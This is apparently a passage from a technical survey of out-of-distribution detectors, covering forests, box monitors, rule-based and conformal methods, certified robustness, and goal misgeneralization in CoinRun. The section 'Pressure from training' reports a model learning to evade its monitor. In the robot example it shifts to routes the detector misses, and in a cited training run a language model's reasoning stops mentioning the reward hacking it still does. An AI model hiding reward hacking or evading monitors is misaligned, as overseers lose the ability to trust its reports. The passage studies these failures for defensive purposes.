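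Isolation forests detect outliers better at the edge of the data. If the ordinary points are the integers 0 to 9 and the outlier is 12, the outlier has the lowest average depth, 2.3, although it is again only three units from its nearest neighbor.

An advantage of the isolation forest over nearest-neighbor detectors is that it doesn't require choosing k. If three outliers lie close together, a nearest-neighbor detector with k = 1 may miss all three. A larger k avoids this but can blur local detail. These results hold exactly only for one feature. Zheng and colleagues showed that the one-feature calculation is already slightly wrong for four points in two dimensions.

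Isolation forests remain competitive on tabular data. *Randomized PCA Forest for Unsupervised Outlier Detection* (Rajabinasab, Pakdaman and colleagues, 2025) lists them and nearest-neighbor methods among the classical detectors that are still state of the art for finding outliers without labels. When Balachandran audited a detector for documents, an isolation forest often outperformed it.

### RF-Deep: a random forest on a network's features

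A random forest learns from labels, so it needs examples of outliers as well as ID data. *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation* (Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan, 2025) describes one called RF-Deep, which detects out-of-distribution inputs to a network that outlines lung tumors in three-dimensional CT scans. The network often draws confident tumor outlines on scans of patients with some other disease.

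For each scan, RF-Deep takes four blocks around the predicted tumors and averages the network's activations within each block, at five stages of the network. A forest of 1,000 trees gives each block a probability of being OOD, and the scan's score is the average of these probabilities. The network doesn't change, so its tumor outlines are as accurate as before.

The table gives results for scans showing pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The fifth detector was trained on three other kinds of outlier but no embolism scans.

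| Detector | Features | Labeled outliers in training | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | Network | None | 87.3% | 45.1% |
| Random forest | Hand-designed | Embolism | 88.7% | 41.1% |
| Linear classifier | Network | Embolism | 92.8% | 28.0% |
| Small neural network | Network | Embolism | 93.0% | 19.3% |
| Random forest | Network | Other diseases and healthy scans | 91.2% | 25.7% |
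| RF-Deep | Network | Embolism | 95.8% | 15.2% |

RF-Deep's AUROC is 8.5 percentage points higher than that of the Mahalanobis distance on the same features. Much of this gain may come from outlier exposure, because a linear classifier trained on the same labeled scans gains 5.5 points and the forest adds only about 3 more. When the forest was trained without embolism scans, its lead over the Mahalanobis distance fell to 3.9 points. But labeled outliers alone aren't enough, since the forest with hand-designed features hardly beat the Mahalanobis distance.

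Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan recommend averaging several forests, each trained on a different kind of outlier, when the type of outlier is unknown. The averaged forests reached an AUROC of 94.7% on scans of patients with COVID-19, a disease absent from their training, compared with 71.2% for the Mahalanobis distance. The difference was much smaller on breast cancer scans, which were also absent from training (97.3% compared with 96.4%).

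The forests need few examples. With 20 ID scans and 20 OOD scans, their average AUROC was above 90%. But the averaged version missed 69% of the embolism scans on which the network had outlined only a very small region. It also raised many false alarms in one test of unfamiliar scanner settings. When Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan left the ID scans from one group of image-reconstruction settings out of training, the forests flagged about 43% of those scans as OOD. The researchers attribute this to other differences between those scans and the rest.

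### Boxes around the training activations

A box monitor records the lowest and highest value of each activation over the training data and flags an input if any activation falls outside its range. *Outside the Box* (2019) describes this method as needing little computation. One pass over the training activations builds the box, and checking an input takes two comparisons per activation.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) points out that a box monitor assumes nothing about how the activations are distributed, but that a single box can be imprecise. If the training data form two groups, one near (0, 0) and the other near (10, 10), a box around both also accepts (0, 10), which is far from either. The usual remedy is to cluster the training data and draw a box around each cluster.

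The original rule can also raise many false alarms. If the values are continuous, each activation of a new ID input has a 2/(m + 1) chance of falling outside the range of its m training values. With 5,000 training inputs, this chance is only 0.04%, but with 512 independent activations, the chance that at least one falls outside its range is about 19%. Real activations aren't independent, so the actual rate will differ. Smaller clusters make the problem worse because each box is built from fewer inputs.

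A graded score avoids this by measuring how badly an input violates the box. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, tested two such scores. One counts the values outside their ranges, and the other adds up the distances by which they miss:

distance to the box = Σ max(L(i) − v(i), v(i) − U(i), 0)

Here v(i) is a monitored value and L(i) and U(i) are its lower and upper limits. If the ranges are 0 to 1, 0 to 1 and 2 to 3, an input with the values 0.5, 1.2 and 5 has a count of 2 and a distance of 0.2 + 2 = 2.2.

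BBAS monitors the features that feed into the final layer, as well as some earlier layers. In a convolutional layer, each channel detects one pattern across all positions in the image. BBAS records the channel's lowest and highest values and the share of positions where it is active. It draws about 70 boxes for each CIFAR-10 class and scores an input against the box it violates least. A weighted version averages this score over all classes, using the classifier's probabilities as weights.

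The table gives near-OOD and then far-OOD AUROC under the OpenOOD protocol. SCALE is a newer activation-shaping method based on ASH.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBAS, count | 90.7% / 94.5% | 77.5% / 88.0% | 79.9% / 91.5% | 75.5% / 91.8% |
| BBAS, weighted count | 90.7% / 94.5% | 80.0% / 88.7% | 83.6% / 94.8% | 78.6% / 95.1% |
| BBAS, weighted distance | 90.8% / 95.1% | 80.3% / 87.6% | 84.1% / 95.1% | 77.9% / 95.1% |
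| KNN | 90.6% / 93.0% | 80.2% / 82.4% | 81.6% / 93.2% | 71.1% / 90.2% |
| SCALE | 84.8% / 86.4% | 81.0% / 81.4% | 84.8% / 94.0% | 81.4% / 96.5% |

The weighted distance matched or beat KNN on every benchmark, without storing the training features. As with the Vendi Novelty Score, some of its strength on ImageNet comes from the class probabilities. Weighting the count raised near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K by about three points each. On two transformers, the weighted count reached 82.3% and 83.0% on near-OOD inputs, while the older detectors in the comparison reached at most 80.1%.

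Monitoring more layers improves detection of some outliers but worsens detection of others. On CIFAR-100, adding the last three convolutional layers to the final features raised far-OOD AUROC from 83.5% to 90.0% but lowered near-OOD AUROC from 79.6% to 77.1%. Yahiaoui and colleagues say near-OOD images share simple patterns such as edges and textures with the training data, so the earlier layers add mostly noise. They didn't tune BBAS on validation outliers, but they compared its design options on the CIFAR test sets, which may slightly inflate those results.

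### Logical rules with weights

A rule can express something people know about the training data, such as that a stop sign should be red and octagonal. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (Kirchheim and Ortmeier, 2025) turns such rules into a detector. Separate neural networks predict a traffic sign's type, color and shape, and the detector checks whether the three predictions are consistent. An input predicted to be a blue, octagonal stop sign violates the rule.

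A Markov logic network gives each rule i a weight w(i), because some rules have exceptions. The OOD score is:

D(x) = −Σ w(i) · φ(i, x)

Here φ(i, x) is 1 if the input satisfies rule i and 0 if it doesn't, so violating a rule raises the score by the rule's weight. A user can trace a flag back to the rules the input violated, which is hard to do when the score is a distance between features.

Rules alone miss any outlier whose predicted properties happen to fit together. Kirchheim and Ortmeier therefore combine them with an ordinary OOD score:

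combined score = D(x) · q(x)

Here q(x) is the share of ID inputs whose ordinary score is at least as high as x's. Suppose the weights add up to 10 and the rule for stop signs has a weight of 5.

| Input | D(x) | q(x) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | −10 | 0.8 | −8 |
| Blue stop sign with ordinary features | −5 | 0.8 | −4 |
| Input with very unusual features that satisfies every rule | −10 | 0.01 | −0.1 |

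Both unusual inputs end up with a higher score than the ordinary stop sign.

Kirchheim and Ortmeier tested the method on German traffic signs, with 43 rules, and on photographs of celebrities' faces. The table gives AUROC and then FPR95. The strict version rejects any input that violates a rule.

| Detector | Traffic signs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules | 86.2% / 93.8% | 51.1% / 91.6% |
| Weighted rules | 86.2% / 93.8% | 84.1% / 41.6% |
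| Ensemble | 99.8% / 0.9% | 83.4% / 43.1% |
| Weighted rules and ensemble | 99.9% / 0.5% | 90.4% / 24.8% |
| Mahalanobis | 99.2% / 1.9% | 95.1% / 17.8% |
| Weighted rules and Mahalanobis | 99.7% / 1.2% | 96.0% / 14.2% |

Adding the weighted rules improved the ensemble and the Mahalanobis score on both datasets. The gains on traffic signs were small because the ordinary detectors were already close to perfect.

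Weighting the rules made no difference on traffic signs, whose colors and shapes follow fixed rules, but it mattered a lot on faces. There was no ready list of rules for faces, so a greedy search tried 702 candidates and kept five, adding a rule only if it raised AUROC by at least one percentage point on validation data that included outliers. One of the five is that a person wearing lipstick has no beard. Another is that a person wearing heavy makeup has gray hair, which is often false. Weights can be negative, so violating such a rule can make an input look more in-distribution.

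The search needs no gradients, but its results depend on the outliers it uses. When the outliers were random noise, it found rules that made the Mahalanobis detector worse. Kirchheim and Ortmeier fit the weights with L-BFGS, an optimizer that uses gradients. This is possible because the likelihood of the ID data changes smoothly with the weights, even though each rule is either true or false.

The networks that identify type, color and shape also need to make different mistakes. When they shared all but their final layers, the AUROC of the weighted rules on traffic signs fell from 86.2% to 53.6%. Ensembles whose members share layers have a similar weakness.

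### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration turns any OOD score into a test with a bounded false-alarm rate. The engineer sets aside n ID inputs that played no part in training the model or the detector, and computes their scores. A new input x then gets a p-value:

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x))/(n + 1)

The detector flags x if p(x) ≤ α, where α is the accepted false-alarm rate. If three of n = 99 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is (1 + 3)/100 = 0.04, so the detector flags the input at α = 0.05. With seven such scores, the p-value would be 0.08 and the detector would accept the input.

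The guarantee requires the calibration inputs and a new ID input to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new input's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The detector flags an input only if its score is among the top five, which happens to an ID input at most 5% of the time. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) describes a flag as rejecting the hypothesis that the input is exchangeable with the calibration data.

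Adding 1 to the numerator and denominator matters when n is small. Without this correction, a detector with ten calibration inputs would flag any input that scored higher than all ten, at any α, and an ID input does so 1 time in 11, or about 9% of the time. With the correction, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, so the detector can't flag anything at α = 5% until it has at least 19 calibration inputs. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), a failure detector for robots, omits the correction and therefore treats its error rate as approximate.

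*Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) also gives a lower limit for the false-alarm rate when scores have no ties. This limit is α(n + 1), rounded down to a whole number and then divided by n + 1. With n = 50 and α = 5%, the rate is at least 2/51, or 3.9%, so the test is only slightly stricter than necessary.

The bound holds on average over possible calibration sets, but an engineer usually has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how much the actual false-alarm rate varies from set to set. If the scores have no ties, the rate follows a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 100 calibration inputs and α = 10%, the actual rate exceeds 15% for about one calibration set in 18. With 1,600 inputs, it is very unlikely to exceed 12%.

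Bates and colleagues also give a method for enlarging p-values so that they are valid for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, their method raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038. The larger p-values give a stronger guarantee, but they also make the detector catch fewer outliers.

When outliers are rare, most flags can be false even if the false-alarm rate is bounded. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of flags that are false. Given p-values for m inputs, it finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most kα/m, then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this limit holds with conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets, even though the p-values all depend on the same calibration data.

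Suppose 10,000 inputs include 100 outliers, and at most 10% of flags should be false. With 999 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. If every outlier scores higher than all the calibration inputs, each gets this p-value, and so do about ten of the 9,900 ID inputs. The procedure then flags about 110 inputs, about 9% of them falsely. With only 99 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value would be 0.01, and the procedure would need at least 1,000 inputs with that p-value to flag any.

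None of these guarantees says how many outliers the detector will catch. Even a detector that scores inputs at random satisfies them.

Outliers hidden in the calibration set make detection harder. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) explains that they usually have high scores, which raises the p-values of later outliers. If five of 99 calibration inputs are outliers, a new input that scores below all five has a p-value of at least 0.06 and is not flagged at α = 5%.

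Exchangeability can also fail in ordinary use. A detector calibrated on daytime camera images may raise far more false alarms at night, and a change in the mix of classes can have the same effect. Ali (2026), in *Conformalized Tree-Based Gradient Ensembles for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Plausible Recourse*, calibrated several detectors to a 5% false-alarm rate on census data. In a group of real test rows that included only people with a favorable outcome, an isolation forest flagged 7.1% and a nearest-neighbor detector flagged 6.4%. The group wasn't exchangeable with the calibration set, which was drawn from everyone.

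Ali notes that calibrating three detectors separately does not guarantee the same limit on false alarms when they are combined. If each has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the system flags an input whenever any of them does, the combined rate can reach 15%. To keep the combined rate to about 5%, an engineer can calibrate each detector at 1.67%, or merge the three scores into one and calibrate that.

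### Where the features come from

Most of these detectors still depend on gradient descent, because they use features or predictions from a neural network trained that way. RF-Deep's forest and BBAS's boxes use a network's activations, and the rules for traffic signs use the predictions of several networks. The compressor correction depends on gradient descent in the same way. Conformal calibration needs no gradients itself, but it can't improve a score's ranking of inputs.

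The learned features can matter more than the method applied to them. On the embolism scans, replacing RF-Deep's forest with a linear classifier lowered AUROC by 3 points, while replacing the network's features with hand-designed ones lowered it by 7.1. If a network gives dogs and cats the same features, neither a tree nor a box can separate them. Similarly, a logical rule can't catch a blue stop sign if the color network classifies it as red.

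Isolation forests avoid this dependence when they work directly on a table of measurements. The forest of Rajabinasab and colleagues also avoids it, splitting the data along principal components computed with linear algebra. For more complex data, *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (2025) uses a Deep Isolation Forest, which passes the data through many neural networks with random, untrained weights and builds isolation trees on their outputs. This allows curved boundaries without gradient descent, but the random weights are not chosen to emphasize the differences that matter for a task.

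## Whether a non-differentiable detector is harder to defeat

An adversary may alter an input so that a detector accepts it. If the detector is differentiable, its gradient shows which small changes lower the OOD score fastest. Trees, boxes and compressors have no such gradient, so a defender might hope that an adversary would have to search without that guidance and would usually fail. A defender might hope the same of a detector that runs on a private server and returns only a flag.

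Defenses built on this idea have a poor record. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defenses and found that seven relied on broken gradients. Six of those seven failed completely and the other failed partially. A theorem gives a stronger reason for doubt because it applies to detectors in general, not just to particular defenses.

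### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2022) that anyone with a detector that withstands small changes to an input could build a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Such classifiers are very hard to build. At the time, the best one for CIFAR-10 without extra training data classified about 79% of images correctly when an adversary could change each pixel value by up to 4/255 of its range.

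The theorem treats a classifier and its detector as one system that either labels an input or flags it. The system is robust at distance ε around an ID input x if it labels x correctly and either flags or correctly labels every other input within ε. Requiring a correct label for x rules out a system that flags everything.

If the system labels an input, the new classifier returns that label. If the system flags the input, the classifier searches within ε/2 of it for a point that the system accepts, and returns that point's label. Suppose the system is robust at distance ε around x, and an adversary has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂.

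1. If the system accepts x̂, its label is correct, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the system flags x̂, the search always finds something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts x.
3. Any point x′ that the search finds is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x. By the triangle inequality, x′ is within ε of x.
4. The system accepts x′, so its label for x′ is correct.

Suppose inputs lie on a line, with a photograph of a cat at 0. The system answers "cat" up to 0.5, flags everything from there to 2.2, and answers "dog" beyond that, so it is robust around 0 for ε = 2. If an adversary moves the photograph to 1, the system flags it, and the classifier searches within a distance of 1, from 0 to 2, where every accepted point has the label "cat". If the adversary moves it to 1.5, the search reaches 2.5 and might return "dog", so the classifier is robust only to a distance of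 1, half of ε.

The classifier can fail only around inputs where the system isn't robust. So if the system is robust at ε around 80% of in-distribution inputs, the classifier is robust at ε/2 around at least 80% of them.

The construction uses only the system's labels and flags, and the proof only compares distances, so neither needs gradients. The argument therefore applies equally to a neural network, a random forest, a box monitor or a detector that uses a file compressor. If robust classification can't be achieved, making a detector non-differentiable doesn't solve the problem.

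Tramèr also proved the converse. One can turn a classifier robust at ε/2 into a detector robust at ε by flagging any input within ε/2 of a point that the classifier labels differently. Robust detection and robust classification are therefore equally hard, apart from the factor of two in distance and the time needed for the searches.

### Fourteen published detectors

Tramèr used the theorem to check the results of 14 published detectors of adversarially altered inputs. For 12 of them, the reported performance implied a classifier far more robust than the best one known.

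The check requires a single figure for how often each system is robust. Many papers report only error rates, so Tramèr added up the classifier's ordinary errors, the false alarms and the missed attacks, and subtracted the total from 100%. For one CIFAR-10 system, the rates were 5%, 20% and 19%, which implies that it handled at least 56% of images correctly. The best known classifier reached 10% at half the distance. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues also failed the check. Its results implied at least 81% on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 20/255 per pixel value, while the best classifier reached 59% for changes of up to 10/255.

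Tramèr's explanation is that most of these papers tested a detector only against a fixed set of attacks, not against an adversary who adapts to it. Other researchers later broke several of the detectors.

Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem much better. One classifier was provably correct on 39% of CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 4/255, and one detector was provably robust on 37% for changes of up to 8/255.

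### What the theorem leaves open

The classifier in the theorem is far too slow to run. Trying just three settings for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values would take 3³⁰⁷² calls to the detector, a number with 1,466 digits. A robust detector would therefore not yield a practical robust classifier, and the theorem doesn't prove that robust detectors are impossible.

How surprising a robust detector would be depends on whether extra computation can make a classifier more robust. Tramèr doubts that it can, because the main obstacle seems to be a lack of data. Training on altered images can already produce classifiers with 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, but they are less robust on new images. This evidence comes from current methods and doesn't prove that extra computation can't help.

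The theorem also covers only whether inputs that fool the system exist, not how much work an adversary must do to find them. A missing gradient affects how long that search takes. A non-differentiable detector may well take more work to defeat, especially if its owner limits the number of calls. But an adversary can use the same substitutes for a gradient as an engineer, so this protection lasts only until someone puts enough effort into the search.

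Finally, the theorem covers only ID inputs that an adversary has changed slightly. It doesn't cover an outlier, such as a photograph of an airplane, that an adversary alters until a cat-and-dog classifier accepts it. It also doesn't cover stickers or patches placed on an image, because the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't obey the triangle inequality.

### Randomized smoothing

A detector can have a guarantee against small changes without having gradients. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved one for classifiers, and a detector that answers "flag" or "accept" is a classifier with two classes. The smoothed detector adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an input, runs the original detector on each copy, and returns the majority answer. If the original detector flags a share p of the noisy copies,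 with p above one half, the smoothed flag holds for every change smaller than:

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58.

The proof considers the worst possible detector. Changing the input by δ moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by δ. Among all detectors that flag a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses flags fastest has a flat boundary at right angles to the move. It still flags this share of the moved cloud:

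Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a change of size 0.3 lowers the share from 99% to 87%, and a change of 0.58 lowers it to 50%, where the majority could flip. Any other detector that starts at the same share keeps at least as many flags. The theorem applies to any detector, including a tree, a set of rules or a program on someone else's server. Cohen and colleagues also proved that one can't guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

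The radius is a Euclidean distance measured on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. A change of 0.58 could alter one value by 148 levels out of 255, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 2.7 levels each.

The noise also gives the smoothed detector a gradient, which an adversary can estimate. The guarantee still holds because the noise limits how large that gradient can be.

This method takes a lot of computation. Nobody can calculate p exactly for a complex detector, so an engineer has to estimate it from samples and use a cautious lower limit. If the detector flags all of 100 noisy copies, the engineer can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38. If it flags all of 10,000 copies, the radius is 0.80. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the time needed for prediction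 and certification as the method's main weakness.

Noise also makes the underlying task harder. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results for smoothed classifiers on ImageNet. The last column is the share of images for which the classifier was correct and certified at the stated radius.

| Radius | Noise σ | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
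| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

Noise creates a further problem for an OOD detector because it may make ID images look unfamiliar. A detector that flags every noisy image would be certified to flag every input, including ID ones, so its threshold has to be set on noisy ID data. The guarantee also doesn't make an answer correct. If the detector accepts 99% of an outlier's noisy copies, smoothing certifies the outlier as ID.

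### Certified OOD detectors

Other certified detectors limit how confident a classifier can become near an outlier. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) introduced one called GOOD. It uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of every activation, layer by layer. If a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, then 2a − b lies between 0.5 and 1.1. The final layer's ranges give an upper limit on the maximum softmax probability (MSP), and training lowers that limit for a set of example outliers.

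These limits are often loose because the method ignores how activations depend on each other. For example, if a can vary over a range of 0.2, the method places a − a between −0.2 and 0.2, although the answer is always 0. These errors build up over many layers, so the method works best on small networks.

ProoD, from *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021), avoids much of this problem by certifying only a separate network that estimates the probability r(x) that an input is ID. It combines this with an ordinary classifier's probabilities:

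P(k | x) = r(x) · P(k | x, ID) + (1 − r(x))/K

If r(x) is 0, all K classes get the same probability. The classifier's own probability can't exceed 1, so the combined confidence is at most r(x) + (1 − r(x))/K. With ten classes and a certified limit of 0.2 on r(x), the confidence can't exceed 28%, whatever the classifier outputs. ProoD also prevents confidence from approaching 100% far from the training data, the problem Hein and colleagues identified in ReLU networks.

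*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) compares these detectors on CIFAR-10. The paper's detector, DISTRO, adds to ProoD a diffusion model that removes noise from each image before classification. ACET, Hein and colleagues' method of training on altered outliers, offers no guarantee. All the detectors use MSP as the score. In the last two columns, each pixel value of an outlier can change by up to 0.01, or about 2.6 on a scale of 0 to 255.

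| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC, unaltered outliers | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 95.0% | 94.6% | 24.5% | 0% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 98.8% | 37.9% | 0% |
| ACET | 91.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0% |
| GOOD | 90.1% | 93.1% | 78.1% | 57.5% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% |

The worst possible AUROC lies between the figures in the last two columns, since a stronger attack could lower the first and a tighter calculation could raise the second. The range is narrow for ProoD but so wide for ACET that the 93.0% may reflect a weak attack more than a robust detector. DISTRO's figure may also overstate its robustness because, as Franco and colleagues note, the random noise in its denoising step makes standard attacks less effective.

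GOOD's accuracy was about five points below the ordinary classifier's, but it also used a different type of network, so certification may not explain the whole loss. ProoD performed almost as well as outlier exposure, but its guarantee is weak, only about ten points better than chance for very small changes. On CIFAR-100, its guaranteed AUROC was 37.7%, which is worse than chance. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust! (2022)* reports that certified defenses could not yet compete with training on altered images at the more common limit of 8/255.

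The guarantee also covers only altered outliers. When an attack changed the pixel values of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images by up to 2/255, ProoD's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 2.7%.

Franco and colleagues also used smoothing, with 10,000 noisy copies per input, to calculate a second guaranteed AUROC, which was 89.0% for DISTRO. This figure is not a true lower limit, because they gave a confidence of 0 to every input they couldn't certify. An uncertified outlier therefore counted as detected even if a small change could have raised its confidence.

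GOOD and ProoD are differentiable and were trained with gradient descent. Their guarantees hold even when an adversary can compute all their gradients, because the protection comes from limiting how much the output can change.

### Pressure from training

Even without an outside adversary, a model can learn to evade the detector that monitors it. If training penalizes flags, reinforcement learning can reduce them with the score-function estimator, which needs the detector's outputs but not its gradients. The model may learn to avoid unfamiliar situations, as the engineer intended, or to enter unfamiliar situations that the detector misses.

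Suppose a robot chooses among three routes and loses 3 points whenever the detector raises a flag.

| Route | Reward | Chance of a flag | Average after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 5% | 0.85 |
| Unfamiliar, usually detected | 2 | 90% | −0.70 |
| Unfamiliar, rarely detected | 2 | 10% | 1.70 |

Training makes the robot take the third route more often. If the robot originally divided its unfamiliar trips equally between the last two routes, the detector caught half of them. After training, the same detector catches a tenth. Smoothing wouldn't prevent this, because its guarantee covers small changes to one input, and the robot has switched to a different route.

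Training has made a language model's written reasoning less informative as a signal, though that signal was not an OOD detector. A model's reasoning can help people notice reward hacking, which is earning a high score without doing the task as intended. If training also acts on the reasoning, the model may learn to hack without mentioning it.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run with this kind of pressure. The run was not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

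If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. The number of hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have fallen from about 89 to 80, while the number left out rose from 11 to 46. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought hacking had fallen slightly.

In a comparable run without direct pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests the pressure caused the decline. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

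If people rely on an OOD detector's flags, it is sensible to keep those flags out of the reward. This may not remove all the pressure toward evading the detector, because engineers who train several models and keep the one with the fewest flags are also selecting for models that the detector misses. A second detector that isn't used in training or selection can help engineers tell whether the flags have fallen because the model behaves better.

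## How detectors perform on agents and language models

Researchers developed most OOD detectors for image classifiers, which process each input separately and don't influence the next one. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) points out that an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, helps to generate its own future inputs, because each action affects what it observes next. A fault can also leave each observation looking normal and change only how one follows from another. Suppose a spacecraft fires its left engine and moves half as far as usual. Its new position and speed may both be ordinary, so only a detector that takes the action into account can detect the fault.

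It is often unclear what counts as in-distribution for a language model. Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, notes that developers don't publish the training data of most large language models. Training also has several phases. A conversation may be similar to text from the first phase, which covers a huge range of material, but unlike anything in the later phases, which teach the model how to behave. Many detectors also need a classifier's logits, whereas a language model gives probabilities only for the next token (a word or part of a word).

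### The moved coin in CoinRun

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past walls, gaps and enemies to reach a coin. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10, and every other outcome gives 0. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced a test in which the coin is always at the right-hand end during training and in a random place afterwards. When the coin is moved, the agent still jumps and avoids enemies skillfully, but it ignores the coin and heads for the right-hand wall. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Placing the coin randomly in some training levels made the failure less common.

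The agent can't learn from the original training levels whether its designers wanted it to reach the coin or the wall, because both goals fit those levels equally well. But it could ask for help. Czempin and colleagues tested this in 2026, and Plaut, a co-author, reports the results. Their agent collected the coin about 95% of the time by the end of training. They then moved the coin and let the agent call a mentor at any step. Once called, the mentor, a second agent that had learned to find the moved coin, played the rest of the level.

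Czempin and colleagues plotted the average reward, or return, against how often the agent asked for help. They compared each detector with an agent that decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the mentor. If the agent averages 8.2 alone and the mentor averages 9.6, calling the mentor at the start of half the levels gives an average of 8.9, so a detector that asks equally often is useful only if it averages more than 8.9. Returns in the experiment ranged from roughly 8.2 to 9.6, so the agent got the coin in most levels even without much help, probably because the coin often lay on its way to the wall.

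| Method | What it reads | Gradient descent to fit it? | Better than asking at random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on action probability | The agent's outputs | No | Yes |
| Timing rule | Nothing | No | Yes |
| Ensemble | Outputs of several networks | Yes | No |
| Deep SVDD on features | The agent's internal activations | Yes | No |
| Deep SVDD on images | The game image | Yes | No |

The first method applies the maximum softmax probability to actions, so the agent asks for help when its most likely action has a low probability. Under the timing rule, the agent asks with the same small probability at every step. A level ends when the agent reaches the coin, so this rule mostly affects long levels. With a probability of 1% per step, the agent asks in 39% of levels that would last 50 steps and 95% of those that would last 300. In the long levels, the agent has probably reached the wall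 without getting the coin.

Deep SVDD is a one-class detector, which means it is trained only on familiar data. It trains a network to map familiar inputs close to a single point, and an input's distance from that point is its OOD score. Plaut suggests that this detector and the ensemble failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a much subtler change than those in the usual benchmarks.

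Even the best methods had only moderate success. The timing rule also works only because reaching the wall is harmless in CoinRun, so the agent can ask for help after making its mistake. If touching the wall killed the agent, the request would often come too late. Plaut proposes changing the game in this way to test detectors on a harmful goal.

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) investigated the failure in an earlier version of the experiment, in which the mentor chose one action at a time and then returned control to the agent. When the agent used any of five scores based on its action probabilities or logits to decide when to ask for help, it asked mostly at the right-hand wall and rarely when it met the coin. Asking at random at each step worked significantly better, probably because the agent got help earlier in the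 level.

The scores in that study also seem to have barely responded to the moved coin. When Trinh and colleagues set a threshold that 20% of steps in ordinary levels would cross, the agent asked for help at close to 20% of steps in the changed levels. If the scores had registered the change, more steps would have crossed the threshold.

Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the changed levels to find out whether better timing was possible. A real detector couldn't be trained this way. Both controllers performed far better than the other methods. The one given the game image requested help at 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The one given only the agent's internal features requested help at 6.1% of steps with the coin visible and 13.4% without it, usually near ledges.

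Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no method that uses only those features can detect that the coin has moved. But the evidence is indirect. Asking near ledges worked so well that the second controller may have ignored information about the coin that the features did contain.

### Faults during an agent's run

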